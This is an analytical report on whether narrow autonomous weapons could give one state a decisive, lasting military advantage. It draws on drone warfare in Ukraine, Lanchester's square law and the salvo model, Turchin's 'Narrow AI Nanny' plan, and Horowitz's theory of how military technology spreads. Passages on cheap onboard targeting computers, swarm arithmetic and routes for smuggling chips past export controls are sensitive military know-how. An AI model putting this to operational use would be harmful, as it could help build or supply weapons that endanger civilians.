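# Could narrow autonomous weapons alone produce a decisive and lasting military advantage?

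## What the question means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had simple ones, such as landmines, for decades. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the war in Ukraine has pushed both sides to build the same ability into cheap drones. Opinions differ widely on where this will lead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google whose companies make drones used in Ukraine, has compared AI's impact on warfare to that of nuclear weapons. Steckler (2026) reports this comparison in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, but expects technical limits, military habits and a weakened industrial base to slow any such change in the United States.

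The question is whether narrow autonomous weapons, without general artificial intelligence, could give one state or ruler overwhelming military superiority that rivals could neither copy nor counter for years. The answer can change depending on how the terms are defined, because a force that can crush a small neighbour may be of little use against a nuclear power.

### Autonomous and narrow

Under the most common definition, from the US Department of Defense, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. Weapons that a human supervisor can override also count, as long as they can work without that supervision. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold it. In 2026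 a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, which adds that the attack must be capable of causing loss of life.

This definition is wide enough to include landmines, missile-defence systems and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on an enemy's radar. Lundgren and Wood think it is too wide to be useful in many debates. But stricter definitions can exclude too much. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and intended to develop none. The wide definition is a better starting point for a question about military power, because a weapon can win a battle without understanding anything.

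A definition of autonomous weapons also needs to distinguish a mine from a drone. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz separates three kinds of system. An automatic system responds mechanically to a trigger, as a tripwire does. An automated system runs through several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system has some latitude, within constraints, in how it reaches a goal. The strategic argument concerns weapons with that latitude, which can travel, search an area and tell one kind of object from another. It applies especially to attritable weapons, which are cheap enough that their owner can afford to lose many of them.

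A narrow system is built for a bounded set of tasks and has no general reasoning ability. Horowitz's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go and could do nothing else. A drone program that recognises fuel tanks and steers towards them is also narrow.

### From the pilot's screen to the machine's choice

Most of the millions of unmanned vehicles that Russia and Ukraine produce each year are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera, finds a target, and steers the drone into it. The weak point is the radio link, which electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving the signals a weapon depends on) can cut. Some units have responded by connecting the pilot to the drone with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the human in full control, while others have handed parts of the pilot's job to software.

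Navigation is one such part. When satellite signals fail, a drone can hold its course by using inertial sensors or by matching the ground below to stored images. Another is automatic target recognition, in which software marks likely targets in the video and the pilot chooses among them. A Ukrainian soldier told Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), that the software detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and puts a small square around it.

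Under terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and onboard software steers the drone to it over the last stretch of flight, even if the link to the pilot drops. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks what it hits. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules at $300 a drone, according to Steckler. Steckler also cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise.

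A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone one step further. Molniya drones struck a gas station and killed three civilians. *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (Meduza, 2026) relays the reconstruction that Ukrainian investigators gave to The New York Times. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place, and stored terrain images keep it on course. When it arrives, the software looks for kinds of object it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picks one. People still made most of the decisions, since they chose the gas station and, beforehand, the kinds of object to hit. But they left the final choice to the software and, because the drone had no antenna, could not call it off after launch.

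Swarming, in which drones share information and coordinate their movements, is a separate ability from selecting targets. A lone drone can select its own target, and a pilot can control a swarm.

### What armies had fielded by late 2026

Neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews, reported before the Zaporizhzhia strike that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. There were isolated exceptions. In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when and how to attack. In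 June 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test from two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met. The test killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which draws on New Scientist and treats the test as a one-off.

Steckler's survey, published on 10 August 2026, reports that the vast majority of drones in the war are far from autonomous and that most FPV drones depend on their pilots' skill. Swarming remains immature, and the head of The Fourth Law called its state "overstated" in January. Autonomy is limited partly because a small drone can carry only a small computer, and the best object-detection programs that run on such hardware perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Smoke, rain and decoys reduce performance further, and it is hard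 for software to distinguish a working vehicle from a wrecked one.

Steckler also writes that all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot. Two weeks later the Zaporizhzhia report contradicted that. Its evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a side in the war, but reporters saw two of the wrecked drones and photographed the Nvidia minicomputer inside each. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas and the absence of any radio signal from the group of about six drones make a pilot very unlikely. They do not show that the drone selected among several possible targets, since it could have flown to a single stored image. The claim that it did select a target depends on the investigators' reading of its code, which they say listed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

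News from the autumn strengthens the case. In October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reported that Russia's long-range attack drones were now using cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others, to strike precisely in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that by 2 December Ukrainian jamming had limited these drones and was forcing them to select targets with their on-board systems. The news site vlasti.net, summarising the Financial Times in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), cites Beskrestnov as saying that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, while one running another program strikes anywhere.

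So autonomy over Kyiv is partly a crude fallback for when a drone's link breaks, and it is still under development. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. In the same brief, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, partly to calibrate their guidance. Ukraine was testing target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea by August, as its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks.

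Steckler's finding that most drones need a pilot therefore still holds, but the claim that all of them do is now false. Russia has repeatedly attacked cities with drones that select their own targets, in groups of dozens at most. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of such drones plausible within the next few years. Nobody has yet seen an army fight that way, so every claim about what autonomous weapons would do in large numbers, hopeful or sceptical, is an extrapolation from much smaller attacks.

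### Decisive against whom

A decisive advantage is enough military superiority to impose terms on a named opponent by force or threat. The superiority required differs greatly among four kinds of opponent.

Against a weaker state, a strong military can usually destroy the opposing forces with the weapons it already has. Autonomous weapons would matter if they made such a victory cheaper, or if they turned it into a settlement when bombing alone could not. Steckler judges that American bombing of Iran has so far failed to produce a settlement.

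An equally strong opponent without nuclear weapons has comparable factories and engineers, so it can build its own drones and defences. The attacker has to win before those are ready, or out-produce the opponent for as long as the war lasts. Few examples fit this case exactly, because most of the strongest military powers have nuclear weapons. Much of the evidence on how closely matched armies adapt to each other's drones comes from the war in Ukraine, which is an imperfect example because Russia has nuclear weapons.

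A nuclear-armed rival could lose every battle on the ground and still destroy the winner's cities. An attacker trying to impose terms on it by force would need counterforce, an attack on the rival's nuclear weapons that prevents retaliation. A few surviving warheads might be enough to make that attack fail. A weapon's ability to destroy tanks and gas stations is weak evidence that it could find submarines or mobile missile launchers.

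When a ruler uses autonomous weapons against the population, a decisive advantage means the power to rule against the will of most citizens. The weapons can be far less capable than those needed against a foreign army, because the population has no air defences or arms industry. Often the obstacle for a ruler is that soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Weapons that need few people to operate them could weaken that restraint.

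### How a lead ends

A state's first-mover advantage is what it gains by fielding a weapon before its rivals. Rivals can end this advantage by copying the weapon or by countering it with a device or tactic that reduces its effect. A lasting advantage has to survive serious efforts at both, and any claim that one exists should include its length in years.

In Horowitz's example, the machine gun helped the attacker while only one side had it. Once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. Copying ended the advantage without bringing back the older way of fighting. The tank later countered the machine gun, and it would have worked just as well for an army that had no machine guns.

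Copying a weapon and countering it require different resources. To copy one, a rival needs parts, money and an organisation able to change how it fights; Horowitz calls the last two adoption capacity. Parts may be the easiest of these to get. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A counter may need no advanced technology. Steckler recounts how US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A weapon that only one country can build may still be easy to counter, and the reverse is also possible.

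### Where narrow ends

Horowitz places AI on a continuum, with single-task programs such as AlphaGo at one end and a general intelligence that could solve a broad class of problems at the other. Autonomous weapons sit near the narrow end. Steckler finds that models combining images with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that reasoning models running on a drone's own computer take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows. A country also does not need to lead in AI to field a weapon that picks targets. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, observes that Russia did so while struggling in the wider AI race.

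Few real military forces use only narrow AI, even when their weapons do, and the number is shrinking. Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, long relied on computer vision, which is narrow software for recognising objects in images. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that this raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The figure rose to 5,000 after Maven added Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. These figures don't measure targets destroyed or battles won. Ukraine uses AI to help plan combat operations and analyse Russian missile attacks as well as to fly drones, according to *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare*. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may take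 the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027.

When a military uses both narrow and general AI, an advantage counts here as narrow if it would remain after human staff or single-task software took over the general system's work. By this test, Maven's first jump, to 1,000 targets a day, counts as narrow, but its second does not. The Zaporizhzhia drone counts in full, and would even if its programmers had used a chatbot to write the code, as long as they could have written it themselves in reasonable time. A forecast in which an AI commander plans the campaign and directs the swarms falls outside the question.

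The rule also affects what we can infer from a real war. If a force using both narrow weapons and general AI wins, the victory is only weak evidence for narrow weapons alone, because the general AI may have contributed. But if that force fails to impose terms, it would probably have failed without the general AI too.

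## The case that massed autonomous weapons could overwhelm any opponent

The first argument for overwhelming superiority is that a state could field autonomous weapons in large numbers. An air force needs years to train a pilot and cannot quickly replace the ones it loses, whereas a factory can copy the same software into every aircraft it builds. A state that could send more weapons than its opponent could shoot down might defeat an opponent with better aircraft and training.

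### What a weapon gains without a crew

A crewed weapon has to be large, relatively slow, safe to operate and able to return to base. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that uncrewed weapons can be smaller, faster, cheaper and disposable, so a state can make many more of them. Earlier drones each needed a human controller, which made large coordinated formations difficult, but AI is gradually removing that need.

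Speed and complexity also favour massed autonomous weapons. No human staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and Ferguson expects that only AI-enabled defences could react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles. Chips have also become cheap enough to put capable software in every drone, which makes jamming less of a threat. Steckler found that object-detection programs still do much worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory, so Ferguson goes too far in writing that AI already surpasses humans at identifying targets. But the argument about numbers can still hold, because a large force can succeed even if some of its weapons miss.

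A January 2026 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines the same advantages. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, centralised with decentralised command, and cyber offence with cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the first comparison. Autonomous aircraft need no pilot training, ejection seats, life support or cockpits. An air force could store them for years, like missiles, and test them occasionally.

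Keeping autonomous aircraft in storage could save even more than their lower purchase price. Air forces fly crewed jets in peacetime largely to keep pilots in practice, which requires fuel, repairs and spare parts. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2023 estimate by US government auditors that sustaining the F-35 fleet over its lifetime will cost $1.58 trillion. Stored aircraft would avoid much of that expense, but they would also age. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian drone makers now measure their product cycles in weeks, so a stockpile built over ten years could consist mostly of obsolete drones. Storage makes more sense for a robotic fighter than for the small drones used in Ukraine.

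Cheap weapons have also become accurate. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that can each hit their targets, a capability once limited to expensive cruise missiles. Earlier armies that relied on numbers had to accept that most of their shells and bombs would miss.

### How far the advocates go

Eric Schmidt's claims are mostly about what to buy. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said that the United States should give away the thousands of tanks it keeps in storage and buy drones instead. Schmidt chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that published *Offset X Evolved* (2025). In American military usage, an offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. *Offset X Evolved* opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2027 and recommends replacing a stockpiling mindset with a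 "production mindset". The aim is to keep up with China, a much more modest goal than overwhelming it.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, also talks mainly about deterrence. In a speech in Taipei in the summer of 2025, he urged engineering students to help build high-tech defences against China. He has said elsewhere that America's allies should become "prickly porcupines" that nobody wants to step on. A country could deter an invasion this way without being able to impose terms on the invader. In *The Drone and AI Delusion*, the pseudonymous military blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2025) thinks that even this promises too much, and accuses Luckey of mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation". Luckey's company sells these weapons, which is a reason to treat his forecasts with caution but doesn't show that they are wrong.

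Ferguson makes the boldest claim of the three, that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran because it lacked a modern drone force. Ferguson argues that with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open. Ferguson expects AI to favour major powers, much as a few giant firms replaced the fragmented early internet industry. Some observers concluded from the same war that cheap drones favour small countries, which Ferguson calls "flatly wrong".

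The evidence that such numbers are possible comes from Ukraine, which by Ferguson's figures makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and hit about 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026 alone. But humans piloted most of these drones, and their main effect has been to stop Russia from advancing. The American force Ferguson imagines would rely on AI models in large data centres to control its drones, and some of that work may need more than narrow AI. His claim explicitly leaves nuclear weapons aside, so it is about what a superpower could do to Iran. He also expects many second-tier powers to acquire substantial drone forces of their own. Ferguson invests in AI companies.

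Chinese military writers have made a different claim, about speed. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college has suggested that combat could reach a "singularity", moving too fast for human minds to follow. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought the idea to English-speaking readers in 2017. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, uses the same word for a stage at which AI has changed battle tactics so much that people can't keep up. If only one side's forces could fight at that speed, the other might lose before its commanders understood what was happening. But a singularity describes the pace of a battle, and both sides could reach it. One writer's phrase also isn't enough to establish what the Chinese military thinks. For a paper on the subject, RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to the Chinese armed forces, from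 January 2024 to July 2025 alone.

*The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) makes a more limited case. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops and vehicles for an attack. Jensen argues that drone swarms can make attacking possible again, as long as commanders have a clear concept for using them, and works through possible American operations in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. Restoring an army's ability to attack is much less than giving it the power to overwhelm any opponent.

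### Lanchester's square law

The mathematical argument for numbers is more than a century old. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how losses mount when every fighter on each side can shoot at every fighter on the other. Suppose one side has X aircraft, each of which destroys p enemy aircraft a minute, and the other has Y aircraft, each of which destroys q. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many opponents are shooting at it:

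dX/dt = −qY

dY/dt = −pX

Multiplying the first equation by pX and the second by qY makes both right-hand sides equal to −pqXY. So pX·dX/dt always equals qY·dY/dt, and it follows that this quantity stays the same throughout the fight:

pX² − qY²

A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number, and the side with the greater strength wins. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, explains that doubling a force once doubled its power, but with machine guns and modern artillery, doubling a force quadrupled its power.

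ScienceBlog cites an example from the RAND report in which 300 advanced autonomous fighters face 950 simple drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone.

Advanced force: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Simple force: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The simple force wins with about 304 drones left, which is the square root of the difference. It has lost 646 drones to destroy 300 fighters. An air force might find such losses unbearable if its aircraft carried pilots, but could accept them if the aircraft were attritable drones.

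ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". It does in the equations, because they contain no element of chance. In a real battle the margin would be thin. The simple force has 950 drones and needs 900 to draw, so a fall of just over 10 percent in each drone's effectiveness would reverse the result. A 30 percent fall, whether from jamming, bad weather or poor software, would leave the advanced force with about 140 fighters at the end. But the simple side could make up for that 30 percent by sending about 1,080 drones. The strongest mathematical point in favour of mass is that, under the square law, a modest increase in numbers can offset a larger loss of quality.

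The ninefold advantage is RAND's estimate of how much more lethal Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was in 1945 than the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. A threefold advantage in numbers would have cancelled it, since three squared is nine. RAND's analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about as large as a quality advantage can get against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, a state that can outnumber its rival by more than three to one has little to fear from better aircraft. But one comparison from one war is weak evidence for this limit, and we can infer little from it about fights between unevenly matched forces.

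Whether mass is also the better purchase depends on price. Suppose both sides spend the same amount, and the advanced aircraft costs c times as much as the simple one. The side with simple aircraft then has c times as many, and it wins if c² is greater than the advanced aircraft's advantage in effectiveness. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Since 4.7 squared is about 22, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective to make up for its price. If the fighters were only nine times as effective, the 950 drones in the example would win and cost about a third less than the 300 fighters.

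The CSIS study is named after the engineer Norman Augustine, who noticed that each generation of fighter aircraft cost far more than the last. It suggests that autonomous aircraft might be a more affordable alternative to crewed fighters but warns that their prices can rise too, citing the US Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft programme, which produced the Valkyrie. That programme aimed for about $3 million an aircraft. By 2023 the US Air Force's secretary, Frank Kendall, expected its next combat drones to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or at least $20 million. At a third of the price, equal spending buys three times as many aircraft, which is exactly enough for a draw if each opposing aircraft is nine times as effective. The case for mass is strongest for simple weapons, but air forces find it hard to keep their weapons simple.

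### The salvo model

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire. Drones and missiles often arrive all at once, and for such attacks the American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a different model, which he designed for missile battles between ships:

losses = (incoming shots − interceptions) / hits needed per target

The calculated losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of defenders. Suppose 20 defenders can each stop four shots, and each needs two hits to be destroyed. Together they can stop an attack of 80 shots. An attack of 120 gets 40 shots through, enough to destroy all 20 defenders. If each defender can stop six shots, they stop all 120.

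| Shots arriving together | Defenders lost if each stops 4 | Defenders lost if each stops 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 140 | 20 | 10 |
| 160 | 20 | 20 |

A defence that stops every shot can thus collapse when the attacker fires 50% more. Timing can matter more than the total number of shots. If the defenders can reload between attacks, 240 shots in three waves of 80 achieve nothing, whereas 120 at once destroy everything. This supports the case for massed autonomous weapons, since software may be better than separate pilots at making hundreds of weapons arrive together.

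The attacker also chooses where to strike. A state might have ten cities, each protected by 20 defenders who cannot move to help the others. If the attacker adds 40 shots, the state has to add 40 interceptions in every city, or 400 in all, because it does not know which city the attacker will choose. Even if an interception cost only a fifth as much as a shot, the state would spend twice as much as the attacker on these additions.

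But the same arithmetic can favour the defender. Raising the number of shots each defender can intercept from four to six turns a total defeat into a battle without losses, and a better radar or a cheaper interceptor might be enough to do this. Attackers would often learn of the improvement only after their attack had failed. The formula also assumes that defences stop every shot up to their limit and none beyond it. In practice, some shots get through early and some defenders keep working after others have run out, so the collapse would probably be less sudden.

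### What has to be true for the numbers to win

In both models, the larger force can win a crushing victory, but only if its opponent has no massed force of its own and it can find its targets and bring its weapons to bear.

The first condition is the easiest for an opponent to remove. If the side with 300 advanced fighters spends its next budget on simple drones, it may soon be able to outnumber the other side, and under Lanchester's law it would then gain the same advantage from its numbers. Every state that can afford a larger force therefore has a reason to buy one, so the law cannot by itself explain why one state would stay ahead.

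The second condition often fails because of distance and geography. Suppose the 950 drones have to attack in two waves of 475, perhaps because their bases are too small to launch them all together. The 300 fighters can then meet each wave separately, destroy both, and have about 200 aircraft left, even though the total number of drones hasn't changed. Cheap drones usually have shorter ranges than expensive aircraft, so an attacker may have trouble gathering them in one place, especially across an ocean. The opponent can also strike them before they take off. Allied pilots in the Second World War often dealt with the Me 262 by attacking it during take-off and landing, when it couldn't use its speed.

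Finding targets matters even more. The square law assumes that every aircraft always has an enemy in view. If both sides have to search, a drone destroys fewer enemies when fewer are left to find, so each side's loss rate depends on its own number as well as the enemy's. Strength then equals effectiveness multiplied by number, without the square. In the RAND example, this reverses the outcome with the same aircraft: the 300 fighters would have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with about 194 left. This is also why hiding matters so much. Burdette and colleagues treat it as a separate competition and expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches.

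The square law has little historical support as a general rule. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted Lanchester's equations to daily data from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that neither the square law nor its main alternatives fitted well. Those were land battles with tanks and artillery, where soldiers could hide and much of the fire was unaimed. Drones might come closer to Lanchester's assumptions over open sea, but probably not when hunting infantry in a forest.

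RAND did not conclude that mass would bring lasting dominance, and a good argument for buying many cheap aircraft does not show that the first buyer will stay ahead. In a "preliminary assessment", Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command means that senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.) According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers expect the advantage to go to whichever side best manages the transition, which may not be the United States.

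### The "Narrow AI Nanny"

The Russian futurist Alexey Turchin proposes a much more ambitious plan in his essay *Narrow AI Nanny*. He believes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that someone therefore has to prevent its creation. In his plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China, first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all rivals. It then uses that advantage to set up a worldwide surveillance system that stops anyone from building dangerous AI.

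Turchin's first step depends mainly on winning a nuclear war, or on being visibly able to win one. Narrow AI might find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, learn the codes that disable them, plant malware in their control systems, or make missiles and drones for a surprise attack cheaper to produce. It might also plan the war as AlphaGo plans a game of Go, although Turchin doubts that anyone could build a good enough model of the world without general AI. Other routes include codebreaking, engineered diseases and molecular-scale weapons. Large drone swarms are only one of the many technologies he lists, and he expects a decisive advantage to require several of them together.

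In the second step, the superpower may not need to fight. It could threaten to disarm its rival and force it to accept inspections, though Turchin thinks it might first have to show that the threat was real. An "AI police" would then watch people and organisations everywhere, predict who might become a terrorist or build an unauthorised superintelligence, and intervene in advance. Turchin describes the plan as "dangerous but realistic" and discusses the risk that a corrupt government or private individuals would take over the system.

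The essay lists possibilities without estimating how likely any of them is, and some, such as surveillance robots the size of a grain of salt, depend on distant or speculative technology. Turchin also defines narrow AI more broadly than this report does. He includes simulations of the whole world and "robotic minds" that process natural language, which would need far more general abilities than recognising a vehicle. Even so, his conclusions are modest. He warns that any decisive advantage would be temporary and might last no more than a year. He also uses the AI researcher Kaj Sotala's distinction between a "major" strategic advantage, which narrow AI could provide, and a far stronger "decisive" one, which requires superintelligence. He places most of his examples in the weaker category.

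Turchin argues that a state may have a decisive advantage without knowing it, because it cannot see what its rivals are hiding. Codebreaking is an exception. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War could tell that Germany had not noticed their success, because it did not switch to harder codes. A state with a large drone force has no such sign. In the salvo example, an attacker would have to know whether each defender could stop four shots or six, since four would mean total victory and six total failure. A government might be too cautious to use a real advantage, or reckless enough to attack because it wrongly believed it had one.

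### Claims that rest on superintelligence

Some of the best-known predictions of military dominance through AI assume superintelligence, not just narrow autonomous weapons. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and enormous numbers of tiny drones that sabotage a rival's nuclear forces. In this scenario, a superintelligence invents the autonomous weapons after compressing decades of research into a few years.

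*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that the first state with superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly. They think rivals would see this coming and sabotage the project before it succeeded. Schmidt recommends cheap drones for today's wars, but this warning is about superintelligence in a later one, so it is not evidence about the drones.

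Others doubt that even general AI would give its first owner such a lead, or at least think states should not act as if it would. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who also worked on RAND's report about quantity and quality, write that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rapidly changing enemy weapons.

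Claims about superintelligence and claims about narrow autonomous weapons differ most in how a military lead is supposed to last. Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence could keep inventing weapons, so that by the time a rival had copied one, it would face a better one. A drone that recognises vehicles cannot design its successor, so its owner has to rely on human engineers or general AI to stay ahead of rivals who may be able to buy the same parts and study wrecked drones.

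## The case that rivals would soon copy them

Some weapons spread to rivals within months, while others have hardly spread in decades. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory tries to explain the difference, and he has applied it to narrow AI.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money a state needs to adopt it and the more its armed forces have to change. A state that lacks the money or the flexibility usually looks for an ally or a countermeasure instead. Most navies, for example, answered the aircraft carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

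Expensive hardware keeps most buyers out, which prolongs the first owner's lead over them, but a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz points out that the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone flown by a distant pilot, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it. Training the algorithm may take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less. A rival who gets hold of the finished program therefore avoids most of the developer's costs.

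Companies also spread a technology when they can sell it to civilians, and competitors in other countries hurry to imitate it. Purely military technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have no such market. Stealth aircraft are also costly and complex, and few states have managed to build them.

Organisational change is harder to measure. An innovation is disruptive if it changes what a force sees as its purpose or lowers the standing of the people who run it, as pilotless aircraft might in an air force led by fighter pilots. Young organisations that spend heavily on research tend to adapt more easily than old and successful ones. Age also matters among insurgents. Suicide bombing costs little, yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up, whereas al-Qaeda, a younger group, did.

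Put together, the two requirements give four simple cases:

| Money needed | Change needed | Who can copy | First-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Almost anyone | Short |
| High | Low | Rich states, as with nuclear weapons | Long over poor states, shorter over rich ones |
| Low | High | Flexible forces, rich or poor | Uncertain |
| High | High | Very few | Long |

When an innovation is cheap but disruptive to adopt, the first mover may gain little, because a rival with fewer old habits can overtake it. Cheap autonomous weapons could be this kind of innovation or the kind that is easiest to copy, depending on how much an army has to change to use them well.

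### Two scenarios for narrow AI

In 2018 Horowitz did not know whether militarily important AI would come from companies or military laboratories, so he considered both possibilities.

In the commercial scenario, the programs that armies need closely resemble those that companies already sell. Google released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and many researchers published their methods. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow closely behind. Rich countries with small populations would have a particular reason to buy autonomous weapons, since machines could replace soldiers they struggle to recruit. A leader's advantage would be short-lived. Horowitz expected that armies with weapons of similar quality would then compete on quantity. The argument for mass would apply again, but several states would be able to act on it.

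In the military scenario, the most important programs have no civilian counterpart. Examples include a system that coordinates a whole operation at machine speed and a swarm that reorganises itself while an enemy shoots parts of it down. Even ordinary image recognition needs protection against jamming and hacking before an army can rely on it. If training also takes enormous computing power, most countries cannot copy these programs. The rest have to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or work out how to build it from what they can observe.

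Horowitz thought the military scenario would concentrate competition among the United States, China and Russia. One of them might pull ahead of the others. But he also called stealth an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries, and suggested that even military AI might be easier to copy than stealth.

### Parts anyone can buy

For the weapons themselves, events since 2018 favour the commercial scenario. Russia's V2U attack drone runs its AI on a $249 Nvidia Jetson Orin module meant for developers and students, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Most of the other parts are Chinese. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in a Ukrainian military intelligence database, also lists a Jetson Orin kit in a long-range Russian drone. By August 2026, Ukrainian specialists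 had found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile too, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

Almost anyone can afford the onboard computing. DroneXL's *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon* (2026) puts the cost of a Russian copy of the Shahed at roughly $20,000, so a $249 computer adds just over 1 percent. Steckler gives a similar price for Ukrainian guidance modules, $300 a drone. Somebody still has to write the software and collect images to train it, but neither task has stopped Russia.

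Export controls have not kept the parts out of Russia either. The United States has effectively banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022. According to TechSpot, smugglers relabel the chips as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. It cites an estimate by US investigators that $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. That would buy about 68,000 modules at $249 each, though much of the smuggled hardware was probably of other kinds. Controls that might hamper a data centre, which needs thousands of expensive chips, do little to stop a drone maker who needs one cheap chip per drone.

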